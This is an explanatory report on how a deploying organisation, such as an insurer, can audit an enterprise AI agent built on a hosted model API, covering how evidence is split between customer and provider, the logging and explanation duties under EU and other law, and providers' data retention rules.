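# Auditing enterprise AI agents that run on a single provider's hosted API

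## What an enterprise agent is and what an audit of it must establish

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out in a loop until the task is done. Enterprise agents work inside companies and public bodies, where they answer customers, update sales records and sort out IT tickets. The deploying organisation is the company or public body that uses the agent and is responsible for what it does. It usually pays a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for access to a model through a hosted API rather than training its own. A hosted API is an interface through which customers send requests to a model that runs only on the computers of the provider or a cloud partner.

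Auditing an agent means working out from evidence what it did, whether that broke a rule, and who should be held accountable. The deploying organisation holds much of the evidence and the provider holds the rest. Most of the difficulty comes from how the evidence is divided between them.

Suppose an insurer runs an agent that reads customer records, then drafts and sends emails about claims. A policyholder complains that yesterday's email about her claim disclosed another customer's data. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with much the same case. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers surveyed by EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, already used generative AI, and drafting emails was among the common back-office uses. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so an insurer whose agent sends emails by itself is somewhat ahead of its peers.

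### The model, the harness and the tools

The model takes in text and generates text. The tools are functions the model can call, such as one that runs a database query. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The insurer's agent would work in much the same way.

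Say a claims handler asks the agent to tell a policyholder that her claim has gone through. The harness, which runs on the insurer's machines, sends the API the instructions written by the insurer's engineers, a description of each tool, and the handler's request.

The provider's server turns the request into a prompt, the text that the model takes in. Customers do not fully control that text. On OpenAI's API, Bolin explains, the server sets the order of the opening items and supplies one of them, a system message that carries more weight than anything the customer has written. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it generates a request to look up the records for this claim number.

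That call is only text. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*. The harness runs the query on the insurer's database and sends the API a second request, which contains everything so far plus the rows returned. The model generates another tool call, this time with an address and the body of an email. The harness sends the email, then makes a third request that includes confirmation that it was sent. The model generates a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends. Sending one email took three requests to the provider, and an agent on a longer task can make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

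The two parties see different parts of this exchange.

| Part of the exchange | What the insurer sees | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool descriptions, the handler's request | Everything | Everything |
| The provider's system message and the finished prompt | Only what the insurer itself sent | Everything |
| The model's weights and computations | Nothing | Everything |
| The model's reasoning on the way to an answer | A summary, where the provider returns one | The full text |
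| The tool call and its arguments | Everything | Everything |
| The database and the code that queries it | Everything | Only the rows that the harness sends back |
| The email leaving the mail server | Everything | Only the harness's report that it went out |

Every action on the insurer's database or mail server goes through the insurer's own code, so the insurer can record all of them in full. It cannot record how the model gets from the rows the database returns to the email it writes. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and only OpenAI's server can decrypt it.

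Some features of hosted APIs move more of the agent's work to the provider. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own machines. One request from the insurer might set off several searches before a response arrives, without involving the insurer's software. The response lists what ran and what came back, but the insurer is relying on the provider's account of those steps rather than its own.

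Long conversations raise a different problem because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, Codex asks the API to compress it. The response includes another encrypted item, which stands in for the earlier exchange. The insurer could keep every original message and still not know how much of their content was in the compressed version the model went on to use.

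*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies security researchers' terms for these degrees of visibility to AI. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means full access to the system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and internal computations, and the ability to retrain it. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, a provider might reveal the probabilities from which the model drew each word. The paper adds a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the provider's documentation, training data and internal test results.

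By these definitions, the insurer has black-box access to the model and white-box access to nearly everything else in its agent. Black-box access also prevents anyone from studying the components behind the API separately, so if the provider filters inputs or outputs, the insurer cannot test that filter apart from the model.

### What an audit has to settle

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, although people often use "accountable" and "auditable" as synonyms. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the agent's behaviour, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

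Their thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true under their definition, which requires a finding that an auditor can reach from the record alone, but it is too strong in the everyday sense of "accountable". A court or regulator could hold the insurer to account for the email even if the insurer had kept no records, and might judge it more harshly for not keeping them.

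Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it took place. The ruling ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from tampering.

A log can record an action without including enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct it. For the insurer's email, the log has entries for a database query at 10:14 and an email at 10:15. Unless it also includes the query and the rows it returned, an auditor can't tell whether the other customer's data came from that query or was already in the conversation.

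Context matters because the same final action can have very different histories. For example, a policy check might block an agent's first draft of an email, the agent might reword it, and a member of staff might approve the second version. If the log holds only the email that was sent, the auditor can't distinguish this history from a run in which nothing was blocked, or from one in which the reworded email slipped past the check.

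Whether the email broke a rule looks like the easy question, since the policyholder has the email in her inbox. But suppose the insurer also requires a person to approve any message containing customer data, and suppose the harness never writes approvals down. Then the answer for that rule is neither "comply" nor "violate". Nian and colleagues give it a third value, ⊥, for undecidable. They also prove a small proposition: if a rule depends on some field, and that field is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, the rule is undecidable from the record. They concede that the result is not deep. It has an unpleasant consequence all the same, because no quantity of other log entries makes up for the missing field, and the insurer cannot add it after the complaint arrives. (All this applies to rules that a program can check. "Treat customers fairly" is not one of them.)

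Using a hosted model makes it harder to establish what was responsible for an error. The claims handler may have typed the wrong claim number. The query tool may have a bug that returns everyone with the same surname. A colleague may have approved the draft without reading it. The insurer can check any of these in its own records, provided it kept them. But the tool may have correctly returned rows for two customers who had been in the same car accident, and the model may have put the wrong one in the email. In that case, the error occurred on the provider's machines. The insurer can show that the model generated the wrong text, but not whether the cause was its own instructions, the provider's system message or a recent change to the model.

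The last question is whether the log can be trusted. The insurer keeps it and also has the most to lose from its contents. If an administrator can edit an entry without detection, an outsider has little reason to believe the other four answers. Nian and colleagues therefore treat the integrity of the evidence as the basis for those answers.

Nian and colleagues leave "Why did the agent do it?" out of their five questions because they audit the actions that a policy covers, not the model's internal state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also requires an operator to establish why the agent took an action, which input caused it and whether any recovery restored a safe state. The car accident case favours this longer list, since it is hard to say who was responsible when the model picks the wrong row without some idea of why it did so. The five questions are therefore best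 read as a minimum.

### Why an agent is harder to audit than ordinary software

If the insurer had sent the same letter ten years ago with a mail-merge program, an engineer would have entered the same claim, reproduced the wrong letter and looked for the line of code that matched the claim to the wrong record. Ordinary software can also behave erratically, for example when two processes interfere with each other, but engineers can read its code and usually find a fault in it.

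Neither half of that method is reliable for an agent. The model's output varies from run to run, so the engineer may resend the identical request and get a good email. The engineer also cannot trace the decision to a line of code, because the model computed it from an enormous number of weights, none of which stands for a rule about whose data goes in which email. The prompt's instructions are readable, but the model does not follow them as reliably as a computer executes code. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, warned in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that even two models from the same provider may react differently to the same prompt.

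Locating a fault is hard even with a complete log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that on Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of multi-agent systems, the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Those were first attempts on unusually complex systems, and later methods should do better.

Some of this difficulty can be avoided. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes how an enterprise prototype was rebuilt after its behaviour had come to depend mostly on an ever-longer prompt. The rebuilt version keeps its rules and checks in versioned code and leaves the wording to the model. On a small set of public data, the checks in code stayed intact when a different model wrote the text. An insurer could similarly use ordinary code to compare the customer numbers in a draft email with the addressee's number. That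 reduces the part of the agent that nobody can read, though the model still writes the email.

The insurer also cannot keep a copy of a hosted model to examine. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, it could have saved the exact file that was running on the day, sent it the same request a thousand times and counted the bad emails. This white-box access would not have produced a readable rule either, but the insurer would have been testing the same model. With a hosted model, it can only resend the request to whichever model the provider now serves under that name.

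*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, calls this a "trust asymmetry", since customers can see neither the deployed model nor how it runs. Its evidence that providers have let quality slip under an unchanged model name is thin, consisting of anecdotes from public forums. But the asymmetry exists even when providers act in good faith, because a well-meant improvement would be just as hard to see from outside.

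The insurer can log every query and every email because it runs its own harness. For organisations like this, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) is too pessimistic when it calls rigorous audit logging infeasible under purely black-box access. Its narrower claim that an outsider cannot reliably attribute an incident to one cause inside the model rather than another holds up better.

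Many organisations buy an agent-building platform instead of running their own harness, and this puts a third company between them and the provider. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze. It concluded that HubSpot cannot anticipate every way its customers will use the agents, and that those customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically.

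### How concentrated enterprise use is

The best current figures come from payments rather than questionnaires. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) draws on the spending of American businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards and expense software. In August 2026, 43.8% of them paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Only 3.6% used open models, and Ramp thinks the true share is lower because this figure includes customers of routing services that also resell closed models. However, the figure would miss firms that run downloaded weights on their own servers, which would make it too low. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business, and the payments include chat subscriptions as well as the API access that agents use.

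These are shares of all businesses, including those that buy no AI. Ramp also reports that 6.4% of businesses that buy AI use open models, which implies that about 56% of all businesses buy AI. On that basis, more than three-quarters of buyers pay Anthropic and about 70% pay OpenAI.

Many of them must therefore be paying both. Early in the year, *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) put the overlap at 16% of businesses, twice the figure of a year before, and the August numbers imply that it has since passed 25%. One of Kharazian's explanations is that the engineers prefer one model and the sales team another, so the company pays for both, but each of its agents may still depend on only one provider.

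Finance, the insurer's own sector, is similar, but the providers rank in a different order. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on external foundation models. OpenAI supplied 76% of industry respondents, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%.

Buying a finished agent does not widen the choice of model provider much. Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, 13 of them enterprise platforms, and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine of the 30 let the user choose between providers. Staufer and colleagues see one advantage in this concentration, since evaluators need to understand only a handful of models. They also point out that a price rise, an outage or a safety lapse at one provider affects every agent built on its models.

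## What the law requires the deploying organisation to prove

The insurer keeps its legal duties when it buys a model from a provider. It has to show regulators and customers how its agent behaved, even where some of the evidence is on someone else's servers. How much it has to show depends on what the agent does. The insurer has fewer duties for an agent that drafts claims emails than for one that sets the price of health cover.

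If the insurer is based in the European Union, three EU laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial firms manage their technology and its suppliers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. DORA and the GDPR already apply. The AI Act has the most detailed rules on logging, but they do not apply yet and may never apply to the claims agent.

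### Which agents count as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's evidence requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, interpret these categories. The law firm William Fry reads the draft as excluding systems that insurers use only for claims management. PensionsEurope objected in its *Answer to ECs consultation on draft guidelines* (2026) that the draft stretched the insurance category to personal pension products, which Annex III does not mention.

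The claims agent is therefore probably not high-risk if it handles only claims. It would be high-risk if the insurer's engineers also let it assess applicants for health cover and quote them a premium. According to William Fry, combining that work with fraud detection would not take the agent out of the category unless the fraud detection were really a separate system with its own purpose.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It came into force six days before that date. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26, which contain the rules on logs, suppliers and deployers, but not Article 53, on the documentation of models.

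The Omnibus confirms that the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption is hard to apply to an agent on a hosted API, because the provider may retire a model and leave the insurer to move to a newer one. The regulation does not settle whether a new model inside the same harness is a significant change of design. An insurer relying on the exemption would at least need to show which model its agent had used, and when.

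### Logs "under their control"

The Act divides the logging duties between the deployer and the provider of an AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the provider is the company that develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. The Act also uses "provider" for companies that develop models, so "builder" here means the company responsible for the whole system, and "provider" still means the company that supplies the model.

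An insurer that writes its own harness around a hosted model is both the builder and the deployer of its agent, while one that buys a finished agent is normally only the deployer. Under Article 25 of the Act (European Commission consolidated text), the buyer becomes the builder if it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk agent be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify when the agent presents a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification" (Article 12(2)), and they must support monitoring by both the builder and the deployer. The article specifies which fields to log only for remote biometric identification, so the insurer would have to choose its own.

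Article 19 requires the builder to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both duties cover only logs "under their control". Financial firms must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

With a hosted model, the words "under their control" cover whatever the insurer's harness records, but not the model's full reasoning or the provider's own records of the web searches it runs. The insurer never had those, so it does not break Article 19 or 26 by failing to keep them.

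But these articles do not oblige the provider to keep them either, because they bind the builder and deployer of the high-risk system, not the supplier of a model inside it. Unless a contract or another law forbids it, the provider could delete the only detailed record of what happened on its side well before the six months end.

Article 26 contains other duties that an auditor could check. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, and tell individuals when it uses the system in decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and inform the authorities. The insurer itself holds most of the evidence, such as training records, notices to customers and incident reports. Monitoring is harder to do well, because the insurer may notice a change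 to the model only when complaints rise.

### The documentation a provider owes

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks) to supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, whether or not the system is high-risk. An insurer that built its own agent can therefore ask for the documentation now. If the insurer bought a finished agent, the provider must give the documentation to the agent's vendor instead.

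Annex XII sets out the minimum contents. They include:

- the model's intended tasks, release date, licence and acceptable use policy
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it, and how the provider selected that data

The information listed in the annex would help an engineer choose a model and connect to it. It would be little use to someone investigating yesterday's email, because the annex doesn't mention test results, logs of individual requests or notice of changes. The provider must document how it tested the model and what it found, but under Article 53 only the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities can request that documentation.

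The insurer has some grounds for asking for more. Annex XII sets only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires documentation that lets builders understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, commits its signatories to keeping the documentation up to date. But Article 53 also protects the provider's trade secrets and confidential business information, and even a candid description of a model's general limitations would not explain why it put the wrong customer's data in one email.

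### Cooperation along the supply chain

For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires the builder and the company that supplies the model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies that such an agreement must cover. It also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

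The Act leaves the content of the agreement vague. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a supplier should have to provide any relevant information that the builder cannot reasonably obtain itself, if the request serves a specific obligation. Schnurr also argues that the builder should be able to ask more about components that have a greater effect on the system's risks. An agent's builder could therefore ask a great deal about the model, which determines every action. It could also reasonably ask for warning of updates, since Schnurr lists upcoming changes among the things that suppliers know and builders may not.

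It is less clear whether a provider can avoid these duties altogether. Article 25(2) applies when a customer changes another company's finished AI system to a high-risk use. That company must then share technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not change the system in this way. Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, contains no such exception.

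Schnurr would nevertheless let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms of service, so that the duties do not spread to every digital service that an AI system calls. That makes sense for a website that an agent searches once and whose owner does not know the agent exists. For the model itself, it could be a large loophole, because a provider could sell to thousands of insurers and banks and use one line in its terms to avoid helping any of them comply. An insurer that used the model for a high-risk purpose anyway would breach its contract and still have all of a builder's duties.

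Schnurr would close part of the loophole by disregarding such a line if the provider markets its model for high-risk applications or has knowingly accepted them. The paper is part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Members including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, but Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views.

An insurer that buys its agent from a platform may have no contract with the model's provider, so Schnurr recommends that the provider pass information to the platform and the platform pass it to the insurer. This is more practical than expecting the insurer to track down every supplier. But as Schnurr acknowledges, Article 25(4) largely does not specify what suppliers owe one another, so the insurer's evidence would depend on the contract between the provider and the platform.

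### Audit rights and exit plans under DORA

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU, with exceptions for some small ones. It covers digital services that a firm buys on a continuing basis, including hosted APIs. Article 28 makes the firm fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations whichever suppliers it uses. The firm must also keep a register of all its contracts for such services.

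The stricter rules apply to services that support a "critical or important" function. Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before it signs a contract for such a service, whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier for other services. An insurer whose agents all use one provider's model would have to weigh that dependence against the alternatives.

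Under Article 30, every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier processes data and require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm, its appointed auditors and its supervisors unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the service as agreed.

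For the same functions, Article 28 requires a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting the business. The contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

The insurer has to decide whether its claims agent supports such a function, and defend that decision to its supervisor. A function qualifies if its failure would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law, so handling claims almost certainly qualifies. The insurer might still argue that it can do without the agent, because staff could write the emails during an outage. That argument weakens once the agent handles more messages than staff could take over, or starts deciding claims.

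DORA is mainly concerned with whether services stay secure and available. An auditor might use its unrestricted right of audit to examine security controls, incident reports and records of changes, but Article 30 does not mention a model's weights or reasoning. The article also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, and a provider that serves thousands of customers from shared machines has an obvious reason to ask for that. Even a thorough inspection might show that the provider changed the model on a certain day without showing why the model chose the wrong row.

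European supervisors can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. An insurer that uses a model through one of those clouds therefore has a supplier under direct EU oversight, but this covers the supplier's operational resilience rather than the quality of the model's outputs.

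### The right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people special rights when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of those words on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated that person a poor credit risk. When the person asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment, the company resisted, citing trade secrecy.

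The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data, in a form that the person could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company could not refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the two sides' interests case by case.

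Dun & Bradstreet Austria had the secrets it wanted to protect, but if the insurer's agent rejected a claim by itself, the insurer would owe an explanation without having some of the information needed for it. The provider would hold that information, so the insurer could not give it to a court. The insurer could change a detail of the claim, run the agent again and see whether the outcome changes, which resembles the kind of explanation that the Court said might suffice. Because outputs vary, it would need many runs, preferably on the same version of the model.

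Having an employee sign off each decision may not avoid the problem. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a claims handler who approved whatever the agent recommended would give the insurer little protection. Records showing that handlers examined the file and sometimes overruled the agent would be better evidence of human judgement than a signature on every case.

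Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is wider than the GDPR right in that it covers decisions people make on the basis of a system's output, but it covers only Annex III systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore treats it as a fallback for people whom the GDPR does not entitle to an explanation. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which starts only in December 2027.

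### US banks and Singapore

American banks have less specific direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced new guidance on 17 April in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). It issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011. The new text excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It is also not enforceable, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it.

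The new guidance covers vendors' products, including how banks should validate them, but it doesn't apply to hosted language models. In the 2011 guidance, which they have since withdrawn, the agencies expected banks to obtain evidence from vendors of how they had developed and tested their models, and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. A bank could still use those expectations as a checklist for its agents.

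Despite this exclusion, generative and agentic AI remain subject to the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors can still criticise a bank when poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. One complaint in American Banker, a trade newspaper, is that bankers are having to sort out agentic AI for themselves. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

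Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, to define checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions, and to test it before release and monitor it afterwards. It also says that people are ultimately accountable for what agents do. A deploying organisation that follows the framework would want evidence of those limits, approvals and tests, and its own harness can produce nearly all of it. For financial firms, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, which cover agents among other systems.

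The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific report from a meeting organised by Singapore, not government guidance. It names auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It concludes that no single actor can ensure that an agent is reliable and secure, since responsibility is spread across developers, deployers and cloud platforms. European law spreads responsibility less evenly, at least for financial firms, which answer to their supervisors for the whole service.

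### Which duties bind the insurer

The GDPR applies to the email that disclosed another customer's data, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. The insurer is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the data, and the provider is normally the "processor", which handles the data on the insurer's behalf. Article 5(2) requires the insurer to be able to show that it complied. Under Article 33, the insurer must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must document the breach in either case.

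Article 28 of the GDPR also requires the provider, as a processor, to allow audits and to give the insurer the information needed to show that the provider meets its obligations. That information would include where the provider stored the customers' records and who could read them, but probably not why the model put those records in the wrong email.

DORA also binds the insurer, and its audit and exit rules depend on how important the agent is to handling claims. Two lighter duties in the AI Act apply even though the agent is not high-risk. The insurer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, and if policyholders correspond directly with the agent, the insurer must make sure they know they are dealing with a machine. In an August 2025 opinion, EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are not high-risk, including the need for adequate records.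 It holds insurers responsible for systems they buy as well as those they build.

The AI Act's rules on logging, written agreements with suppliers and explanations do not apply to the claims agent, and will not in December 2027 unless its purpose changes. The American guidance is for banks, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. But without a log of the query, the rows and the approval, the insurer would struggle to show a data protection authority how the breach happened.

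| Duty | Does it bind the claims agent now? | Evidence needed | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate proper handling of personal data and report breaches (GDPR) | Yes | The query, the rows returned, the email and any approval; how the provider stored the data | Insurer for its own systems; provider for storage on its servers |
| Explain a solely automated decision (GDPR) | Only if the agent decides claims | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Insurer for its rules and inputs; provider for the model's full reasoning |
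| Register technology contracts (DORA) | Yes | An up-to-date list of contracts and the services they cover | Insurer; provider for details of its subcontractors |
| Secure audit rights and assess dependence on the supplier (DORA) | Only if the agent supports a critical or important function | The contract, a concentration assessment, security and incident reports | Insurer for the contract and assessment; provider for the reports |
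| Maintain a tested exit plan (DORA) | Only if the agent supports a critical or important function | The plan and the results of testing it | Insurer |
| Record events and keep logs for at least six months (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | No; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Automatically generated logs | Insurer for the harness and tools; provider for steps on its servers |
| Agree in writing what help the supplier will give (AI Act, Article 25) | No; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | The agreement, known limitations, technical access | Both for the agreement; provider for the rest |
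| Supply model documentation to builders (AI Act, Article 53) | Yes, but the duty is the provider's | The contents listed in Annex XII | Provider |
| Explain a decision based on a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 86) | No; in practice from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Insurer for the procedure; provider for the model's full reasoning |

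## Recording what the agent did

A harness can log only what passes through it, so how much of the claims email the insurer can reconstruct depends mostly on whether the agent's loop runs in the insurer's own harness or on the provider's machines. The insurer's engineers probably made that choice for other reasons.

### Who runs the loop

Anthropic offers both arrangements. Customers of its Messages API write their own loop, as the insurer did. Claude Managed Agents, which is still in beta, also supplies the harness. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the customer defines the agent's model, instructions and tools, starts a session and sends it messages. Anthropic's software runs the loop, and the agent's commands run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that either Anthropic or the customer hosts.

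Anthropic stores the history of events in each session and lets the customer fetch all of it, which may be more than a hastily built harness would have logged. But the history is Anthropic's own account of what ran, and the customer can delete a session through the API at any time. An insurer that relied on this history would need to copy it into its own storage before anyone could delete it.

Anthropic also maintains the harness. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents this as a benefit to customers, since the harness "evolves alongside the model". It also gives an auditor another possible cause to investigate when the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent began to summarise long conversations sooner, the reason might be a change to the harness, which the insurer did not write and has no version history for.

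If the insurer hosted only the sandbox, the agent's commands would run on the insurer's machines, but Anthropic would still store the transcript. With the option Anthropic calls self-hosted Managed Agents, the customer stores the transcripts, according to its *API and data retention*.

An agent can hand parts of its task to sub-agents, which further complicates the record. Bengio and colleagues report that Managed Agents limits how far this delegation can go and isolates the sub-agents' contexts from one another. The isolation helps contain mistakes, but the main conversation may then include only a sub-agent's answer. If a sub-agent had looked up the two customers from the car accident, the insurer would need that sub-agent's own record to find out which rows it received.

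### State that stays with the provider

An insurer that runs its own harness can still lose parts of the record, one feature at a time.

OpenAI's API can store a conversation between requests. The harness sends the new message with the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's server supplies the earlier conversation. A log of outgoing requests then contains the identifier in place of that conversation. The harness can avoid this by turning storage off and resending the whole history each time, including the encrypted blocks of reasoning.

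Those blocks have become more important to an audit. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 models receive their own reasoning from earlier turns by default, which its earlier models did not. Reasoning that the insurer cannot read may therefore influence an email several turns later. The insurer should log the field in each response that shows which setting was in force.

Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with an encrypted item, hides more. If a handler had told the agent early on never to mention the other driver, nobody at the insurer could check whether the item still contained that instruction. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla.ai, adds that developers cannot translate the item for another provider's model. Mozilla.ai is building a rival way to manage this state, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks. The insurer's harness could write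 and log its own plain-text summary instead, but the agent would perform somewhat worse.

Mozilla.ai makes a similar complaint about memory, the notes that an agent carries from one session to the next. It argues that developers can't easily search, edit or export individual facts when a provider stores them. This is too sweeping, because Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that customers can export, with a log of which agent and session wrote each one. Developers can also redact content from a file's history, which helps when a policyholder asks the insurer to erase her data but means that the history is not proof of what the agent once remembered. Anthropic's Messages API has a simpler option, a memory tool that keeps the files in the customer's own storage.

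Hosted tools leave their own traces, which can disappear quickly. When OpenAI's model runs code in a hosted container, the files it creates last only until the container expires or is deleted. Anthropic keeps the equivalent data for up to 30 days. If the agent calls a third party's tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, that third party's retention policy applies. A single run could therefore leave evidence with several companies that delete it on different dates.

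### How long the provider keeps its copy

Providers keep prompts and responses partly to make features work and partly to catch misuse. Neither purpose requires them to preserve evidence for a customer's audit. Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store requests or responses. Banks and insurers often want this for their own customers' data.

In 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and required 30 days' retention instead. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI responded to the same problem with Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal, while the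 prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls.

Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in September, after businesses objected, by introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Eligible customers can now use the same models under a form of zero retention in which the safety data goes to their own storage. Anthropic and OpenAI document the following main rules as of late 2026.

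| Arrangement | The provider's copy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API, default settings | Responses for at least 30 days; misuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases |
| OpenAI's Responses API, zero data retention | No prompts or responses, with narrow exceptions |
| OpenAI's endpoints for stored conversations and agents | State kept until the customer deletes it; not eligible for zero retention |
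| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, version 5 onwards | Prompts and responses for 30 days |
| The same models with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | None with Anthropic; sealed safety data in the customer's storage |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents, hosted by Anthropic | Transcripts kept until the customer deletes them |
| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to two years, even under zero retention |

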